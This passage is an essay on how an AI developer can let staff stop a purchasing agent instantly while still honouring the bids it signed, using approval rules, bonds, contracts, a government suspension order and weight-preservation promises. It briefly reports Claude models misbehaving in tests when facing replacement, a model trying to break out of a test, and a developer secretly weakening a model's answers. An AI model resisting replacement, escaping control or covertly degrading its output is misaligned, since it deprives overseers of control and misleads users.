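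Anthropic stopped quickly and restarted slowly. It paused the riskier training environments for several weeks while it built new monitoring, and some were still awaiting human review at the end of August. In April it had frozen all changes to its production training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of those environments for problems and reinstated them only after fixing them. A company that can accept such delays in its own research can probably accept a fast stop and a slow restart for some of its products.

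### Leaving the stop free

The workshop needs the developer to honour its order, but it doesn't need a faulty agent to keep running. A promise can therefore leave the developer free to stop the agent at any time and restrict only changes that would benefit the developer at the workshop's expense.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude allows such a promise. Anthropic warns that an AI that always submits to its developer is also dangerous, because its good behaviour then depends entirely on the developer's. It asks Claude to support correction that comes through Anthropic's official decision-making processes, and holds that a group inside the company that bypasses those processes has no legitimate authority over the model. If a developer made outside approval part of its official process, a manager who bypassed the approvers would likewise lack legitimate authority. Claude may also refuse to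 take part in something it finds abhorrent, as long as it does not resist being stopped. Under these rules, an agent could perhaps decline to send the workshop a dishonest excuse, but it would not be allowed to prevent the developer from switching it off.

A developer can call any override a safety stop. Anthropic, for example, secretly weakened Fable 5's answers about building frontier language models, and still called the measure a safeguard when it apologised for hiding it, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop these refusals entirely. There may be good safety reasons for the restriction, but it would also suit a company that wanted to slow down its competitors, and users cannot tell which reason mattered more.

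A stricter definition of "safety" would help only a little, since the developer knows far more about its agent than anyone who might dispute the label. It is better to make the label irrelevant. If the developer is still bound by everything the agent agreed to before it was stopped, the developer has little to gain from a false emergency, and nobody has to decide urgently whether an emergency is real.

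### The cost of waiting for approval

Suppose a developer did require approval to stop its agent, and each of five approvers can be reached within an hour with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The chance of reaching at least three is the sum of the chances of reaching exactly three, four or five:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 = 0.942

| Approval needed | Chance of reaching enough approvers within an hour |
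|---|---|
| Any one of five | 99.97% |
| Any three of five | 94% |
| Three of five, including two outsiders, if the group has three outsiders | 88% |
| Three of five, including two outsiders, if the group has only two outsiders | 63% |
| All five | 33% |

The rule that needs all five fails two times in three. Requiring two outsiders adds far fewer failures if the group has a third, because otherwise a single outsider on a long flight can block approval. These figures are also optimistic, because five people in the same time zone are asleep at the same time, and an approver who answers the phone still has to understand the problem.

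Suppose a faulty purchasing agent makes six bad bids an hour, each costing the developer $3,000. An engineer who stops it in ten minutes limits the loss to about $3,000, while waiting an hour for approvers raises it to $18,000. With a more dangerous agent, some of the harm would fall on other people.

Letting one person stop the agent is fastest only if that person answers. A single engineer who can be reached within an hour 80% of the time is less reliable than the three-of-five rule. If either of two engineers can act alone, the chance of reaching someone within the hour rises to 96%, and with three it is 99.2%. The person on duty should therefore be able to stop the agent alone, and so should each backup. Software can also have this power, as with the filter Anthropic built to end a test when a model tries to break out.

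### A purchasing agent with protected bids

Here is one way to combine a free stop with restrictions on everything else. The developer's agent sends suppliers signed bids, each of which is an offer to buy certain goods at a certain price. The developer publishes these rules:

- The company must honour a signed bid for 90 days, whatever happens to the agent.
- The person on call may stop the agent at once, for any reason.
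- Changing or restarting the agent requires the consent of three of five approvers, including at least two outsiders, and seven days' public notice.
- The agent cannot sign a bid above a published price limit, or have more than a published total outstanding.

The group has three outsiders and two employees, so the employees can't approve a change by themselves. Ninety days gives the workshop four weeks to make its brackets, 30 days to be paid and about a month to sort out any dispute.

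The seven days' notice gives the approvers time to read the proposed change. It also lets the workshop know that the agent it is negotiating with will soon behave differently, so the workshop can finish the negotiation first or wait to see the new version. Seven days is too short to protect an order already under way, so the bid itself has to remain valid after the change.

A change to these rules needs longer notice than a change to the agent. If the developer could end the protection with 60 days' notice, and gave that notice the day after signing a 90-day bid, the last 29 days of the bid would be unprotected. The notice period must be at least as long as the longest promise, here 90 days, or the old rules must continue to apply to bids already signed.

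#### A real fault

One night the agent starts ordering ten times as many brackets as the factory needs. The engineer on call stops it after ten minutes, but it has already signed one bad bid. The developer has to honour that bid or pay the workshop to be released from it. This seems fair, since the developer chose the agent and could test it, whereas the workshop could do neither. The published limits cap the loss, and the workshop can check them before it starts work.

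The engineers then find the fault, propose a repair and give notice. During the week, the developer's staff buy what they need by hand. Because the agent is off, it is doing no further damage, so the repair is urgent only for commercial reasons and the approvers need not waive the notice period for safety.

This reasoning fails if stopping the agent is dangerous. An agent that controls a hospital's ventilation cannot stay off for a week. The approvers would have to agree in advance on a simpler version that the person on call could switch to immediately. The rules would also work badly for a popular chatbot. OpenAI took about a day to replace its sycophantic model with the earlier version, and hundreds of millions of users would not have accepted a week without the chatbot. A purchasing agent is easier to stop because people can do its job for a while.

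#### A regretted bargain

The price of brackets falls after the agent has signed the workshop's bid, and management wants to withdraw. Stopping the agent doesn't cancel the bid. Neither does retraining the agent or editing its instructions, even with the approvers' consent, so the company would still owe the money. A purchasing manager can email the workshop to withdraw, since no control on the agent prevents that, but the company would then be openly breaking its own published rule.

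The developer can still pay the workshop to release it, as any buyer could, but it can no longer grant the release itself.

#### A false emergency

If management tells the person on call that someone has hacked the agent, she should stop it without asking for proof. If the claim is false, the stop gains the developer nothing on bids already signed and leaves it without the agent for at least a week. The developer avoids making new bids, but it never promised to make any.

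A false emergency could still hurt the workshop in two ways. First, it could delay an order that still needs something from the agent, such as approval of a drawing. The developer should name an employee to complete open orders while the agent is off. Second, the rules protect only what the agent signs as a bid, not its other promises. If the agent had agreed to keep the workshop's lowest price secret, the developer could stop the agent and read the price in its records, so confidential information needs separate protection.

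#### When a stop is too expensive

The week's wait discourages people from stopping the agent over false emergencies, but it may also discourage them from stopping it in real ones. Suppose the agent saves the developer $2,000 a day, so a week-long stop costs $14,000. The person on call notices something odd and thinks there is a 10% chance of a fault that would cost $50,000. The expected loss from letting the agent run is $5,000, so a manager who looked only at the company's costs would leave it on.

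Governments have the same problem when they write trade agreements. In *The optimal design of international trade institutions*, Rosendorff and Milner model agreements with an escape clause, which lets a country break its obligations for a time if it accepts a penalty agreed in advance. They find that such clauses make agreements easier to reach and cooperation more durable, as long as the penalty is neither too light nor too severe. Countries would use the clause constantly if the penalty were too light, and a country under heavy pressure may abandon the whole agreement if it is too severe.

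The developer can make stops cheaper without weakening the workshop's protection. A restart needs approval because it could conceal a change and because someone independent should confirm that the fault is gone. If the alarm was false and attestation shows that the agent is identical to the stopped version, one day's notice is enough. The stop then costs $2,000, less than the expected loss of $5,000, so the person on call has good reason to act.

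### Signed bids after a stop

The design depends on the rule that bids survive a stop. Publishing that rule doesn't make it legally binding, but a contract would. Before the agent makes its first bid, the company and the workshop could sign an agreement in which the company promises to honour any bid with the agent's signature. A court would then be asked to enforce a promise between two companies, which is much more familiar than an agreement made by an AI model. The contract should also cover what happens if the agent stops, who accepts delivery, and how the workshop proves that a signature is genuine. The contract's main weakness is that suing may cost more than the brackets are worth.

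A bond avoids most of that expense. The developer deposits money with a third party, who pays the workshop if the developer fails to honour a valid bid. A bond of 10 would fully compensate the workshop for a cancelled order, even if the developer went bankrupt.

A smaller bond may be enough to win the order. With a bond of *B* and a chance *p* of cancellation, the order is worth

4 × (1 − *p*) + (*B* − 6) × *p* = 4 − (10 − *B*) × *p*

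At *p* = 0.5, this is above zero once *B* exceeds 2. A developer with 40 such orders open would have to deposit a little over 80, compared with 400 for full protection. The smaller bond pays the workshop for taking a risk but does little to reduce it, because the developer will still cancel whenever cancelling saves more than the bond.

The bond should pay out when a bid goes unpaid, not merely because the developer stopped the agent. If every stop cost the developer 400, the person on call would hesitate even longer. A bond also lets the developer back out of an order that turns out to be harmful. If the agent has bought a dangerous chemical by mistake, for example, the developer can refuse delivery at once, and the supplier gets paid without anyone having to prove the danger.

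### Orders that approvers cannot refuse

A government can override an agent through its developer. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop any foreign national from using them. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. A US official confirmed that Commerce sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

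Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it the same day. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reported that the letter threatened criminal charges, so refusing would have been risky. If the company had needed an employee's approval to comply, the employee could hardly have withheld it. An outsider might have been more willing to refuse, but a developer should not design a system that makes it unable to obey the law. The rules for the purchasing agent avoid this problem because one person can stop the agent without asking anybody.

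The order's legality was unclear. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that a person who sends a prompt and reads the answer has received an export, since the model's weights never leave the company. A lawsuit filed on June 23 made a similar argument. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of the House of Representatives asked Commerce for the order's legal basis and the name of the person who would decide whether to restore access.

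The official in charge of export controls later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026).

The government controlled the restart as well. On June 26 it let a listed set of organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and on June 30 it withdrew the remaining controls. Fable 5 came back on July 1, after 19 days, with a new filter. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the filter blocks the technique behind the government's concern more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before.

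Under the purchasing agent's rules, the new filter would have needed three approvers and a week's notice. If the developer had given notice only on June 30, the agent would have stayed off until July 7. Outside approvers who were foreign nationals presumably could not have tried out the changed model while the order was in force. If two of the three outside approvers had been foreign, the developer could not have obtained the two outside approvals it needed. A developer that recruits approvers from several countries, which is otherwise sensible, should name substitutes for this case.

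The workshop's bid would have stood, because the order restricted the use of two models and not the payment of suppliers. A different order, such as a sanction against the workshop's owner, could forbid the payment. Neither an approver nor a bond could then help, since whoever held the bond would have to obey the same law. The contract can at least limit the exception to what an order requires and to the time the order is in force. It can also require the developer to show the workshop the order if the law allows. Otherwise a developer could use a narrow order to excuse a broad cancellation.

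### A promise to keep old weights

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 4, 2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of models it uses significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons include users' attachment to particular models, researchers' needs, and tests in which some Claude models misbehaved when they faced replacement.

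Anthropic calls this a "small and low-cost first step". The promise is fairly credible because storing a file costs little, so the company will seldom be tempted to break it. A promise not to override an agent is hardest to keep when an override would benefit the company greatly, so keeping the storage promise is little evidence that Anthropic would keep that one.

The promise also leaves Anthropic free to replace, retrain or switch off any model. It covers storing models but not keeping them in service, because the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number. Anthropic did keep Claude Opus 3 available to paying users after retiring it in January 2026, but in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* it declined to promise the same for every model.

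Even this easy promise now has an exception. Anthropic mentioned none in its November announcement, but in its January constitution it excludes extreme cases, such as a legal duty to delete the weights. It also says in the constitution that it will try to preserve the weights if the company ceases to exist. Zvi Mowshowitz had already pointed out in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that the promise didn't cover this case, and suggested arranging for others to take over the task.

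Preserved weights could still be useful to a counterparty. A developer can undo an improper change to an agent only if it has kept the earlier version's weights, instructions and tool settings. It could add the instructions and settings to its weight archive at little cost and publish a fingerprint of each version. An outsider could then check periodically that the archived copy matched its fingerprint and still ran.
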